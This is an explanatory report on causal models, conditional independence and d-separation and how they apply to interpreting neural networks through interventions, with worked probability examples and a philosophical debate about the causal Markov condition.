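# Causal abstraction and conditional independence: explaining what a neural network does from its causal structure

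## What does it mean to describe a neural network as a system of causes?

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple model of causes and effects accurately summarizes a more detailed one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) lists weather patterns, human brains and epidemics among the systems researchers have studied with it. For an artificial neural network, the detailed model is the network itself, with its thousands or billions of numerical parts, and the simple model is a short algorithm that a person could follow on paper. Geiger and colleagues propose the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithm a network carries out by examining its internals.

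Conditional independence is an older idea that applies to the same systems. Two quantities are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one gives no further information about the other. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out which conditional independences follow from the arrangement of causes in a system. Causal abstraction uses his way of writing down causes.

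A neural network is a long calculation made of many small, similar steps. Each step takes in some numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. Training automatically adjusts the weights, a little at a time, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Programmers don't choose the individual weights, so they can't say offhand what method the finished network uses.

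### Causes, arrows and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed by its own function from its direct causes and, where there is chance, its own noise term. A two-variable example from Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics*, has a disease of severity $x$ and a symptom of severity $y$:

$$x = u_X, \qquad y = \beta x + u_Y$$

Here $u_Y$ is everything apart from the disease that affects the symptom, $u_X$ is whatever causes the disease, and $\beta$ is how much the symptom worsens when the disease worsens by one unit. The equals sign in a causal model is an assignment, so $y$ gets its value from $x$ and never the reverse. This rule is needed because the second equation can be rearranged as $x = (y - u_Y)/\beta$, which looks as if the symptom caused the disease.

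The causal graph records this direction with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, in this case one arrow from disease to symptom. Pearl stresses that the assumptions lie in the arrows one leaves out. Leaving out an arrow commits the modeller to there being no direct influence, while drawing one only allows for an influence, which the data may later show to be small.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Formally, it replaces the variable's equation with a constant, which Pearl writes as $do(X = x)$. If a painkiller forces the symptom to zero, the equation for the disease does not change, so the patient is as ill as before. A cure that forces the disease to zero also lowers the symptom to $u_Y$, because the symptom's equation still holds.

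Intervening on a variable can give a very different result from observing it. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, illustrate this with two dice, of which an observer sees only the sum and the difference. The difference is zero with probability 1/6. An observer who sees that the sum is 2 knows that both dice show a one, so the difference must be zero. But if somebody overwrites the sum with 2 whatever the dice show, which is the intervention $do(\text{sum} = 2)$, the probability of a zero difference stays at 1/6 because the sum has no effect on the difference.

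### Independence and conditional independence

Two variables are independent if the probability of any pair of values is the product of the separate probabilities, $P(A, B) = P(A)\,P(B)$. The two dice are independent: a double six has probability 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36, and a look at one die is no help in guessing the other. Conditional independence is the same condition, applied separately for each value of a third variable:

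$$P(A, B \mid C) = P(A \mid C)\,P(B \mid C)$$

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and two clerks, without communicating, each write down the result. Each clerk makes a mistake one time in a hundred. Before anyone opens the notebooks, the chance that the first reads "heads" is 50%. If the second reads "heads", that chance rises to about 98%, so the notebooks are strongly dependent. But if we see that the coin landed heads, the chance that the first notebook reads "heads" is 99%, whatever the second contains. The notebooks are therefore independent given the coin, and we say that the coin screens off one notebook from the other.

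The causal graph for this story has an arrow from the coin to each notebook and no arrow between the notebooks. We can infer from the graph, without knowing the error rates, that the notebooks are independent given the coin. This follows from the causal Markov condition, which holds that a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything that is not its effect.

### The network as a causal model

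In a feedforward network the calculation runs in one direction, through groups of units called layers. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) sets out a small one as a chain of three functions, each of which takes the result of the one before:

$$X \xrightarrow{\;f_1\;} H_1 \xrightarrow{\;f_2\;} H_2 \xrightarrow{\;f_3\;} Y$$

$X$ is the input, $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the activations (the numbers that the units take on) in two hidden layers, and $Y$ is the output. This already has the form of a structural causal model. The activations are the variables and the wiring diagram is the causal graph. As *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) spells out for networks of this type, each unit's mechanism consists of its weights, a constant called the bias, and the simple function applied to the sum. For a unit $j$ with inputs $n_1, n_2, \ldots$ the mechanism is

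$$h_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\, n_i + b_j\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ might replace negative numbers by zero and leave positive ones alone. There are no noise terms inside. Once the input is fixed, so is everything else, and chance comes in only through the choice of input.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the causal model as the network together with a distribution of inputs, which represents the behaviour to be explained. A network has the same mechanisms whether its inputs are arithmetic problems or geography questions, but the probabilities differ, so the independences may differ too.

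We can also choose how much of the system each variable represents. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses a single notation in which a variable can be a whole layer of a network or a step in a symbolic program. This makes it possible to compare a network and an algorithm as objects of the same kind.

Researchers can intervene on a neural network exactly. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a tiny network that outputs a positive number for "true" and a negative one for "false". On the input [0, 1], its two hidden units take the values −0.34 and 0.94, and the output is −1.2, or "false". Setting the first hidden unit to 1.34, with the input and the other hidden unit unchanged, changes the output to 0.48, or "true". Researchers can compute this effect directly instead of estimating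 it from a sample. Geiger and colleagues contrast this with weather, brains and economies, where no scientist can measure and adjust every small part. In most sciences, the mechanisms are hidden and researchers have to infer them from data, but a neural network's mechanisms are stored in a file. Bareinboim and colleagues remark that anyone who has the mechanisms can compute the answer to any causal question.

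### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers, a kind of network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. At every position in the text the network maintains a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer changes the stream by adding to it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the update at layer $l$ and position $t$ as

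$$z_t^{l} = z_t^{l-1} + a_t^{l} + m_t^{l}$$

where $z$ is the residual stream. The term $a$ comes from the attention layer, which consists of several attention heads working side by side. Each head computes how much weight to give to the current position and each earlier one, and brings over a mixture of information from those positions in that proportion. The term $m$ comes from a small feedforward network, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the network converts the final state of the stream into the probabilities for the next token.

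McGrath and colleagues treat a transformer in the same way as the three-function network above, writing that "the compute graph is the causal graph". The input tokens come from outside the model, and its variables are the outputs of the heads and MLPs and the successive states of the stream. Arrows run from lower layers to higher ones, and from earlier positions in the text to later ones, because the design prevents a later token from affecting the activations at an earlier position. A researcher intervenes by replacing one of these values, such as the output of an attention layer, with the value it has on some other text, then running the rest of the calculation.

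The causal model here describes the network. One could describe a pocket calculator in the same way, so the description doesn't imply that the network reasons about causes. McGrath and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether networks form causal models of their training data.

### Everything known and little understood

Geiger and colleagues note that every low-level causal fact about a network is available to anyone who has its weights, but that these facts do not give people an understanding of the principles behind its behaviour. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab calls this "something of a paradox". A person can step through a network's operations one by one, as teachers do in class, and still not know whether it is robust to unusual inputs, treats groups of people fairly, or is safe to deploy.

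More interventions of the same kind do not help by themselves. *The Tangled Web They Weave* points out that intervening on single units shows that each has a causal link to all the units downstream of it. This only reproduces the wiring diagram, which the experimenter already had.

Size makes a neural network harder to understand, but even very small networks can be hard to understand from their weights. Geiger and colleagues consider a task with two pairs of shapes, in which the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. An algorithm can solve it with seven variables: four for the shapes, two for whether each pair matches, and one for whether those two results agree. Their network for the task has three weight matrices with 144 entries in all. They report that when the weights come from training, looking at them gives no insight into whether the network uses the algorithm.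 The weights alone don't provide a set of variables in which the calculation makes sense.

Even when we know all of a large model's equations and weights, it can take an experiment to discover how the model responds to an intervention. McGrath and colleagues studied a language model with 7 billion weights and disabled single attention layers by replacing their outputs with outputs from other prompts. They expected the damage to be at least as great as the layer's direct contribution to the answer, but for most layers it was smaller. When they disabled layer 18 in one example, the attention part of layer 20 contributed more than before and made up for some of the loss.

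An explanation needs far fewer variables than the network, but they must still give correct answers to "what if" questions. The detailed causal model, with its units and weights, is the low-level model. The short algorithm, written as a causal model over a few meaningful variables, is the high-level model. The Stanford AI Lab post gives the simple example of a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that it first computes $S_1 = x_1 + x_2$, keeps the third number separate, and then adds the two. On the input 1, 3, 5, this high-level model gives $S_1 = 4$ and the output 9. If $S_1$ had been 9, the output would have been 14. If the hypothesis is right, some part of the network represents $S_1$, and setting that part to the state that represents 9 must make the network output 14.

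Correct answers on ordinary inputs would not be enough to establish this. An algorithm that adds the second and third numbers first gives the same total for every input, but has no variable $S_1$. A description can also match every output while leaving out a working part of the system. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which the input is 0 or 1, two internal units A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A shortened description that keeps A and drops B gives the right output for both inputs. But if B is set to 1 while the input is 0, the system outputs 1 and the shortened description still predicts 0.

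*Dead Salmons* leaves it to the researcher to state which questions a simpler model of the network should answer, what form that model may take, and how to measure its errors. Causal abstraction sets a demanding standard, under which intervening on the network and then summarising the result must give the same answer as summarising the network and then making the corresponding intervention on the summary.

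### What "higher-level function" means here

This report uses addition with a carry as its standard example of a causal model. To add 27 and 35, a schoolchild adds 7 and 5, writes down 2, carries 1, and adds that 1 to 2 and 3, which gives 62. The causal model of this procedure has the four digits as inputs and three other variables. The carry $C$ is 1 if the units digits add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. The final digit of the answer is the last digit of the units sum. The number of tens is the sum of the two tens digits and $C$. Setting $C$ to 0 changes the answer from 62 to 52, and setting $C$ to 1 in the sum 21 + 34 changes the answer from 55 to 65.

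A quantity like the carry is a summary variable, which is a high-level variable computed from many low-level ones. A network that adds numbers may have no single unit for the carry. Geiger and colleagues note that individual units commonly help represent several concepts at once, so the carry may be a pattern across a large group of units, some of which also help represent the final digit. A higher-level function is a computation described in terms of summary variables and carried out by many units together.

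Two similar-sounding terms mean other things. Programmers and mathematicians call a function "higher-order" if it takes functions as its arguments. Differentiation is higher-order because it takes a function and returns another, whereas adding with a carry takes only numbers. Statisticians speak of higher-order interactions when three or more variables depend on one another in a way that no pair of them reveals. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, the result of the first, the result of the second, and whether they match are pairwise independent, yet any two of them determine the third. Such interactions can occur among single units as well as among summary variables, and finding one is not enough to identify the algorithm the network carries out.

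## Why do components with shared inputs become independent once those inputs are fixed?

If two clerks record the same coin toss and make mistakes independently of each other, their notebooks are independent given the result of the toss. Once that result is fixed, only the first clerk's mistakes can change the first notebook, and those mistakes are unrelated to the second clerk's.

Let $X$ be the coin and let $A$ and $B$ be the two notebooks. As a structural causal model,

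$$A = f(X, U_A), \qquad B = g(X, U_B)$$

where $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the noise terms, here the clerks' mistakes. Assume that $X$, $U_A$ and $U_B$ are jointly independent, meaning that the probability of any combination of their values is the product of the three separate probabilities. If $X$ has the value $x$, then $A$ is $f(x, U_A)$, which varies only with $U_A$, and $B$ is $g(x, U_B)$, which varies only with $U_B$. So

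$$\begin{aligned}
P(A=a, B=b \mid X=x) &= P(f(x,U_A)=a,\ g(x,U_B)=b \mid X=x)\\
&= P(f(x,U_A)=a,\ g(x,U_B)=b)\\
&= P(f(x,U_A)=a)\;P(g(x,U_B)=b)\\
&= P(A=a \mid X=x)\;P(B=b \mid X=x)
\end{aligned}$$

The second line drops the condition $X=x$ because the noise terms are independent of $X$. The third line splits the probability into a product because the noise terms are independent of each other. The last line puts the condition back, which is valid for the same reason as dropping it, and the result is the definition of conditional independence. This holds for any functions $f$ and $g$, even if they are the same.

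Pairwise independence of $X$, $U_A$ and $U_B$ would not be enough. If $U_A$ and $U_B$ were two fair coin flips and $X$ recorded whether they matched, any two of the three would be independent, but fixing $X$ would make $U_A$ and $U_B$ dependent, because each would then determine the other.

### The numbers for two noisy copies

Suppose that $X$ is 1 or 0 with equal probability and that $A$ and $B$ each copy it with an error rate of 0.1. Each copy is 1 half the time, so if they were independent, both would be 1 with probability 0.25. In fact there are two ways for both to be 1. Either $X$ is 1 and both copies are right, or $X$ is 0 and both are wrong:

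$$P(A=1, B=1) = 0.5 \times 0.81 + 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.41$$

Seeing that $A$ is 1 therefore raises the probability that $B$ is 1 from 0.5 to 0.82. But if we already know that $X$ is 1, then $B$ is 1 with probability 0.9 whatever $A$ is, so the probability that both are 1 is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Now suppose both clerks watch the coin through the same window, and one time in ten a reflection makes them both misread it. Each notebook is still as reliable on its own, but given $X=1$, the probability that both read 1 is 0.9 instead of 0.81, and the notebooks always agree. The third line of the derivation fails because $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the same variable. Fixing a shared input removes only the dependence that comes through that input, so the notebooks remain dependent through the reflection.

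### Pearl's theorem

The same reasoning works for models of any size. Pearl calls a model Markovian if its graph has no cycles and its noise terms are jointly independent. Every Markovian model satisfies the causal Markov condition, a theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) credits to Pearl and Verma. An equivalent way to state the condition is that the joint distribution of the variables factorises into one term for each variable given its direct causes, written $pa_i$ (for "parents"):

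$$P(v_1, v_2, \ldots, v_n) = \prod_i P(v_i \mid pa_i)$$

To prove this, we number the variables so that causes come before their effects, which is possible because there are no cycles. For any distribution, the joint probability is the product of the terms $P(v_i \mid v_1, \ldots, v_{i-1})$. With this ordering, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, each term conditions on all the direct causes of $V_i$ and none of its effects. The model computes the earlier variables from earlier noise terms, which carry no information about $U_i$. Once we know the direct causes of $V_i$, only $U_i$ can still change it, so we can delete the other earlier variables from the term.

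For the noisy copies with separate errors, the factorisation is $P(x)\,P(a \mid x)\,P(b \mid x)$. The probability that both copies are 1 is again 0.41, the sum of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405 for the case where $X$ is 1 and 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005 for the case where $X$ is 0 and both copies are wrong. In larger models, the factorisation greatly reduces how many numbers are needed. A full probability table for ten yes-or-no variables needs 1,023 separate numbers, but if no variable has more than two direct causes, the factorisation needs at most 40.

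The factorisation also gives the effect of an intervention. Under Pearl's rule, we delete the term for the variable we set and keep the others. If we write a 1 in the first notebook regardless of the coin, $P(a \mid x)$ disappears and $P(x)\,P(b \mid x)$ remains, so $B$ is still 1 with probability 0.5. Observing a 1 in the first notebook would have raised this probability to 0.82.

The theorem depends on the assumption that the noise terms are independent. They are correlated when a model leaves out a common cause, like the reflection in the window. Researchers call a set of variables causally sufficient if no omitted variable directly causes two of them, and they usually assume that the noise terms of such a set are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this assumption is very close to what one might have hoped to prove. It amounts to assuming that noise terms,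 rather than observed variables, are uncorrelated when they have no causal connection.

### Chains, forks and colliders

The causal Markov condition covers the case where we know all the direct causes of a variable. Often we know only some of the causes, or something else, such as an effect. Pearl's criterion for these cases is d-separation, which we check by tracing paths through the graph. A path is a sequence of variables in which each is joined to the next by an arrow pointing in either direction.

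In a chain, $X \rightarrow Y \rightarrow Z$, the middle variable passes on the influence of the first. Suppose $X$ is a fair coin flip, $Y$ copies $X$, and $Z$ copies $Y$, each copy with an error rate of 0.1. Then $X$ and $Z$ agree 82% of the time. But once we know $Y$, also learning $X$ doesn't help us predict $Z$. The two clerks and their coin form a fork, $A \leftarrow X \rightarrow B$, where knowing the middle variable also makes the two ends independent, or "screens them off" from each other.

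A collider is a common effect, $X \rightarrow Y \leftarrow Z$, and knowing its value can make two independent causes dependent. Pearl's example is two independent coins and a report that at least one of them landed tails. Before the report, the first coin is tails with probability 1/2, however the second landed. After the report, which rules out two heads, the probability is 2/3. If we then learn that the second coin landed heads, the first must be tails. If the second landed tails, the probability that the first did too is 1/2. Statisticians call this kind of dependence Berkson's paradox.

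An unreliable report has a similar but weaker effect. If it is wrong one time in ten, then after a report of "at least one tails" the first coin is tails with probability 0.9 if the second landed heads, and 0.5 if the second landed tails. d-separation therefore has to account for conditioning on a collider's effects as well as on the collider itself.

Let $S$ be the set of variables whose values we know. A path is blocked by $S$ if some non-collider on the path is in $S$, or if some collider on the path is outside $S$ and has no descendants in $S$. If $S$ blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given $S$ whatever functions the model uses. Geiger, and Verma and Pearl, showed in the 1980s that this criterion is complete, meaning that it identifies every conditional independence that follows from the causal Markov condition.

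Suppose a judge compares the two notebooks and announces whether they agree. This adds a second path between them, $A \rightarrow M \leftarrow B$, where $M$ is the announcement. If we know only the coin, both paths are blocked and the notebooks are independent. Learning the announcement as well opens the path through $M$ and makes them dependent. Given that the coin is 1 and the notebooks agree, $A$ is 1 with probability 0.81/0.82, or about 99%, and looking at $B$ then tells us $A$ with certainty. Conditioning on more variables can therefore create dependence. A researcher who examines a neural network only on the inputs it answers correctly is conditioning on a common effect of its units, and may find correlations that the selection produced.

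Pearl describes these conditional independences as the main way to test a causal model without an experiment. The chain of three variables contains seven assumptions, one for each missing arrow and one for each pair of uncorrelated noise terms. Data on the three variables cannot test any of these assumptions individually. Together, though, they imply that the two end variables are independent given the middle one, and data can show this to be false.

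### Graphs that data cannot tell apart

Data can rule out a graph, but even unlimited data may be consistent with several. The chain $A \rightarrow X \rightarrow B$, the reversed chain $A \leftarrow X \leftarrow B$ and the fork $A \leftarrow X \rightarrow B$ all imply that $A$ and $B$ are independent given $X$, and they imply no other independence. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent.

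A fork and a chain can have the same joint distribution. In the fork, $X$ is a fair coin, and two clerks copy it to produce $A$ and $B$, each with an error rate of 0.1. In the chain, $A$ is the coin, $X$ is a copy of $A$, and $B$ is a copy of $X$, with the same error rate. All three variables are 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 in both models, and every other combination of values also has the same probability in both, so no amount of observation can distinguish them. Setting $A$ to 1 does distinguish them, because it leaves the probability that $B$ is 1 at 0.5 in the fork but raises it to 0.82 in the chain.

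In a collider, by contrast, the two ends are independent until we learn the middle variable. No other graph on three variables implies exactly that pattern. In general, two graphs without cycles are Markov equivalent if they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not joined by an arrow. Methods that infer causal graphs from data, such as the PC algorithm of Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, therefore start with colliders when working out which way the arrows point.

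These methods need an assumption beyond the causal Markov condition, which implies independences but never dependences. Inferring a missing arrow from an independence in the data requires faithfulness, the assumption that the graph implies every independence in the data. Faithfulness can fail, and it often does in a deterministic network.

### Reichenbach's common cause principle

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed an early version of screening off in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. He reasoned in the opposite direction, from correlations to causes. Hofer-Szabó's *The Common Cause Principle* quotes his slogan: "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause". If both lamps in a room go out at the same moment, we look for a blown fuse, because two bulbs are unlikely to burn out together by chance.

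Reichenbach's principle is that if two events $A$ and $B$ are positively correlated and neither causes the other, they have an earlier common cause $C$. This cause must meet four conditions. $A$ and $B$ are independent given $C$, they are independent given that $C$ does not happen, and $C$ makes each of them more likely, which counts as two conditions. Together the four imply the correlation, and a little algebra gives its size:

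$$P(A, B) - P(A)P(B) = P(C)\,P(\bar{C})\,\big[P(A \mid C) - P(A \mid \bar{C})\big]\,\big[P(B \mid C) - P(B \mid \bar{C})\big]$$

Here $\bar{C}$ means that $C$ does not happen. For the noisy copies the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16, which is the gap between 0.41 and 0.25.

Reichenbach's own example was a theatre company whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the food is tainted on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on others. Each is therefore ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. The principle explains this pattern over many nights, but not what happened on any one night. When both actors are ill, the probability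 that the food was tainted is 0.877, and in the remaining cases they fell ill separately.

The causal Markov condition implies a general version of the principle. If two variables are correlated, some path between them has no collider. If neither causes the other, that path must contain a common cause, and conditioning on all their common causes screens off the two variables. Conditioning on only one of them may not be enough. If the actors also shared a cold dressing room, their illnesses would still be correlated after we knew about the food. A variable that screens off two others is not necessarily a common cause, since the middle variable in a causal chain does too.

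Reichenbach also hoped to use forks to define the direction of time, on the grounds that correlated events usually have an earlier event that screens them off and rarely a later one. But a fork implies the same independences as a chain in either direction, so screening off can't show the direction of causation. According to the encyclopedia, he would have done better to use colliders.

Some counterexamples to Reichenbach's principle depend on what counts as a correlation between two events. In an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so high values of one tend to go with high values of the other, although nobody supposes that they have a common cause. The usual reply is that successive years are not independent draws from a fixed distribution, so the match between the two series is not a correlation in the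 sense the principle requires. But strictly excluding series whose values depend on earlier ones would also exclude Reichenbach's own example, because an actor who is ill today is more likely to be ill tomorrow.

In another case, a dart lands at random on a board with one marked region inside another. Landing in the inner region guarantees landing in the outer one, and if the throw is truly random, conditioning on an earlier event doesn't make the two independent. The principle has to be restricted to distinct events, but it is hard to say exactly what makes two events distinct.

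### Cartwright's factory

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that a common cause can fail to screen off its effects even when the model leaves nothing out. She imagines a factory that makes a chemical for treating sewage. Once started, the process produces the chemical with probability 0.8, and it releases a pollutant exactly when it produces the chemical. Neither substance causes the other. Given that the process has started, the probability of getting both is 0.8, whereas independence would require 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

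The arithmetic is the same as for the two clerks and the reflection, where recording the reflection as a variable restored the independence. No added variable can do that here, because Cartwright stipulates that the process is indeterministic, so nothing beforehand decides whether the reaction succeeds. If it succeeds with probability $q$, both effects occur together with probability $q$, while independence would require $q^2$. The example depends on chance because the two are equal when $q$ is 0 or 1.

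Clark Glymour, one of the developers of causal modelling, objected that no such factory exists. This objection matters if the causal Markov condition is a generalisation about the actual world, because Cartwright then needs a real example to refute it. If the condition is instead part of the concept of causation, a coherent imaginary factory is enough.

The best candidates for counterexamples to screening off come from quantum physics. Suppose a 2 kg brick breaks into two pieces by a truly random process. One piece weighs 1.2 kg exactly when the other weighs 0.8 kg, so fixing everything before the break does not screen off one weight from the other. In classical physics, hidden factors determine how a real brick breaks, but on some interpretations of quantum mechanics, some processes are truly random and still conserve a total quantity. *Interactive Causes* (Schurz, 2017) treats indeterministic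 decay as the main counterexample and revises the theory of causal graphs to allow for it.

Physicists have also measured correlations between distant particles that no common cause meeting certain requirements can explain. One requirement is that the hidden causes are unconnected to the experimenters' choices of what to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that these experiments are not strictly empirical evidence against Reichenbach's principle, because nobody can test the requirements independently.

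Hausman and Woodward (1999) defend the causal Markov condition in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*. They argue that anyone who thinks of causes as ways to manipulate their effects is already committed to it. They start from what philosophers call modularity, the idea that each effect has its own mechanism, which one could in principle disrupt without disturbing the others.

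In the clerks example, once the coin is fixed, any change in the first notebook comes from $U_A$, which affects only that notebook. Each mistake the first clerk makes is therefore like a small intervention on $A$. If the second notebook changed along with these mistakes, we would have the kind of evidence that normally shows that one thing causes another. But the first notebook has no influence on the second, so the two must be independent given the coin.

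In *Modularity*, Cartwright (2001) rejects the claim that causation requires modularity. Her example is a toaster in which a lever moves the rack and also breaks the electrical circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so no separate cause can move only the rack, yet the lever plainly causes the rack to move. She also considers a device sealed in a vacuum so well that nobody can affect one step of its mechanism without affecting all the others. If causation required modularity, either nobody could build such a device or its steps would not really cause one another. She thinks modularity makes causes easy to test, and that its defenders have mistaken it for a requirement of causation.

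The toaster is a good objection to modularity as a universal law, but it does not violate the causal Markov condition. The lever's position determines the state of both the rack and the circuit, so once the position is known, neither can vary and they cannot be correlated. A system can therefore satisfy the condition even if its mechanisms cannot be manipulated separately.

Hausman and Woodward accepted that Cartwright had found gaps in their proof and set out to reconstruct the argument in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004). In *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), they added that violations of the condition conflict with a widely shared expectation that correlations do not arise spontaneously. Cartwright replied in *From metaphysics to method* (2006) that their premise concerns which tests show a relation to be causal, which is a different matter from whether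 causes can be used to manipulate effects. She also held that the proof was invalid and that causal claims can be testable without the causal Markov condition.

The argument depends heavily on the expectation about spontaneous correlations, because being able to manipulate mechanisms separately does not guarantee that their noise is independent. When a reflection misleads both clerks, we can still overwrite the first notebook without changing the second, but the notebooks remain correlated given the coin. To derive conditional independence from separate mechanisms, we must also assume that whatever still varies in each mechanism varies independently. Hausman and Woodward make a good case that we rely on this assumption whenever we treat an unexplained correlation as a sign of a missing cause. Cartwright's factory example shows that it is a substantive assumption about the world, which a single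 chancy step with two effects would violate.

Neither side's argument undermines the derivation for $A$ and $B$, which is a mathematical result about models with independent noise terms. A feedforward network with no internal randomness trivially meets that requirement. Its units also have separate mechanisms, which a researcher can overwrite one at a time.

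## What does this independence tell us about a trained network, where only the input varies?

A trained network satisfies the causal Markov condition, but this tells us very little, because each unit in a layer is a fixed function of the previous layer's activations. Once we fix all of those activations, each unit has only one possible value, and constants are always independent. If $A$ and $B$ are two of the units and $x$ is the state of the previous layer, then $P(A=a \mid x)$ and $P(B=b \mid x)$ are each 0 or 1. The joint probability $P(A=a, B=b \mid x)$ is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise, so it always equals their product.

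By the same arithmetic, $A$ is independent of itself given $x$. That requires $P(A=a \mid x)$ to equal its own square, so it must be 0 or 1. *Bayes-Ball* (2013) states more generally that a set of known variables determines another variable exactly when that variable is independent of everything in the model, including itself, given the set.

The clerks' notebooks were a different case because each clerk could still make a mistake after we fixed the coin. The claim that the notebooks were independent given the coin was a claim about those mistakes, and data could have shown it to be false. Once we fix a trained network's input, its activations are constants, so no data could show that they are dependent.

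### A layer with two units

Suppose a network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are independent and are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. It has two units,

$$h_1 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2)$$

where relu replaces negative numbers by zero.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

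Each unit is active for one input pair in four. If the units were independent, both would be active for one pair in sixteen, but they are never active together. Once both inputs are fixed, each unit's value is constant.

If we fix only $x_1$, at 1, exactly one of the units is active, and $x_2$ determines which. Each is active half the time, so if they were independent, both would be active together a quarter of the time, but they still never are. Fixing half of the shared input has strengthened the dependence from a correlation of −1/3 to −1, so each unit's value now determines the other's. Similarly, a researcher who varies the wording of a prompt while keeping its topic fixed shouldn't expect two units that both respond to the topic to become independent.

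Independence can still be informative in a deterministic network if the inputs we leave free are independent of each other. Suppose we add a third input $x_3$ and a unit $h_3 = \mathrm{relu}(x_2 + x_3)$, and fix $x_2$ at 1. Then $h_1$ varies only with $x_1$ and $h_3$ only with $x_3$. Each is active half the time, and both are active a quarter of the time. The free inputs have the same role as the clerks' mistakes. This result depends on $x_1$ and $x_3$ being independent in the data, which is rarely true of two words in a sentence.

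### Units that switch on at random

In a restricted Boltzmann machine, an older kind of network, units have their own randomness. The machine has a layer of visible units, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units, with connections only between the two layers. Each hidden unit computes a probability from the visible units $v$ and then switches on with that probability:

$$P(h_j = 1 \mid v) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\sum_i w_{ij} v_i + b_j)}}, \qquad P(h \mid v) = \prod_j P(h_j \mid v)$$

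If we give two hidden units the same weights as $h_1$ and $h_2$ above, their sums on the input (1, 1) are 2 and 0. They switch on with probabilities 0.88 and 0.5, so both are on with probability 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.44. If we ran the machine many times on this input and found both units on together in half the runs, we would know that something besides the input linked them, such as a direct connection or a shared source of randomness. An unrestricted Boltzmann machine has connections between hidden units, so the product formula generally fails there.

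The hidden units of a restricted Boltzmann machine are independent in the same sense as the notebooks, although the machine's connections have no direction, so it isn't a causal graph. A language model usually has no randomness of this kind. Even if a program picks the next token at random, it does so after the last layer, and the token then becomes part of the next input.

### Why observation cannot reveal the wiring

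Faithfulness, the assumption that the graph implies every independence in the data, fails in a deterministic network. Suppose $X$ is a coin flip, $A$ copies $X$, and $B$ copies $A$, without error. The graph is the chain $X \rightarrow A \rightarrow B$, which does not imply that $A$ and $B$ are independent given $X$. They are independent anyway, because $X$ determines both. If $B$ copies $X$ directly instead, the graph is the fork $A \leftarrow X \rightarrow B$, but the data are the same because all three variables still always agree.

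Someone who assumed faithfulness would remove the arrow between $A$ and $B$, which is right for the fork and wrong for the chain. They would also have to remove the other two arrows, because $X$ and $B$ are independent given $A$, and $X$ and $A$ are independent given $B$. This leaves three variables with no causal connections, although their values always agree.

Noise would let us tell the chain from the fork. Suppose each copy has an error rate of 0.1 and $X$ is 1. In the chain, $B$ is 1 with probability 0.9 if $A$ is 1, but only 0.1 if $A$ is 0. In the fork, the probability is 0.9 either way. The two differ only when $A$ differs from $X$, which never happens in a deterministic network, whatever the input. We can create this case by intervening. If we set $A$ to 0 while $X$ is 1, $B$ changes to 0 in the chain and stays at 1 in the fork.

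We know how a network's single units are wired together, but not how summary variables such as the carry in addition are connected. Suppose a network adds 27 and 35, one pattern of activations tracks the carry, and a later pattern tracks the number of tens in the answer. The network might use the carry pattern to compute the tens, or it might compute them separately from the digits. In either case, both patterns are functions of the input, so they are independent given the input. If we overwrite the carry pattern with the state that represents 0 and the answer falls from 62 to 52, the network uses the carry pattern. This is why interpretability research relies on interventions and uses correlations mainly to decide where to intervene.

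Geiger and colleagues leave probability out of their theory of causal abstraction because neural networks are deterministic. They define a variable $Y$ as a direct cause of $X$ if, for some setting of all the other variables, changing $Y$ changes the value that $X$'s mechanism computes. No real input has to produce that setting.

### D-separation

Geiger, Verma and Pearl (1990) extended d-separation to deterministic variables and called the result D-separation, with a capital D. Pearl, Geiger and Verma had already stated the rule in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations* (1989). It is the same as d-separation, except that the set $S$ of known variables also blocks a path if it determines any non-collider on the path or the variable at either end.

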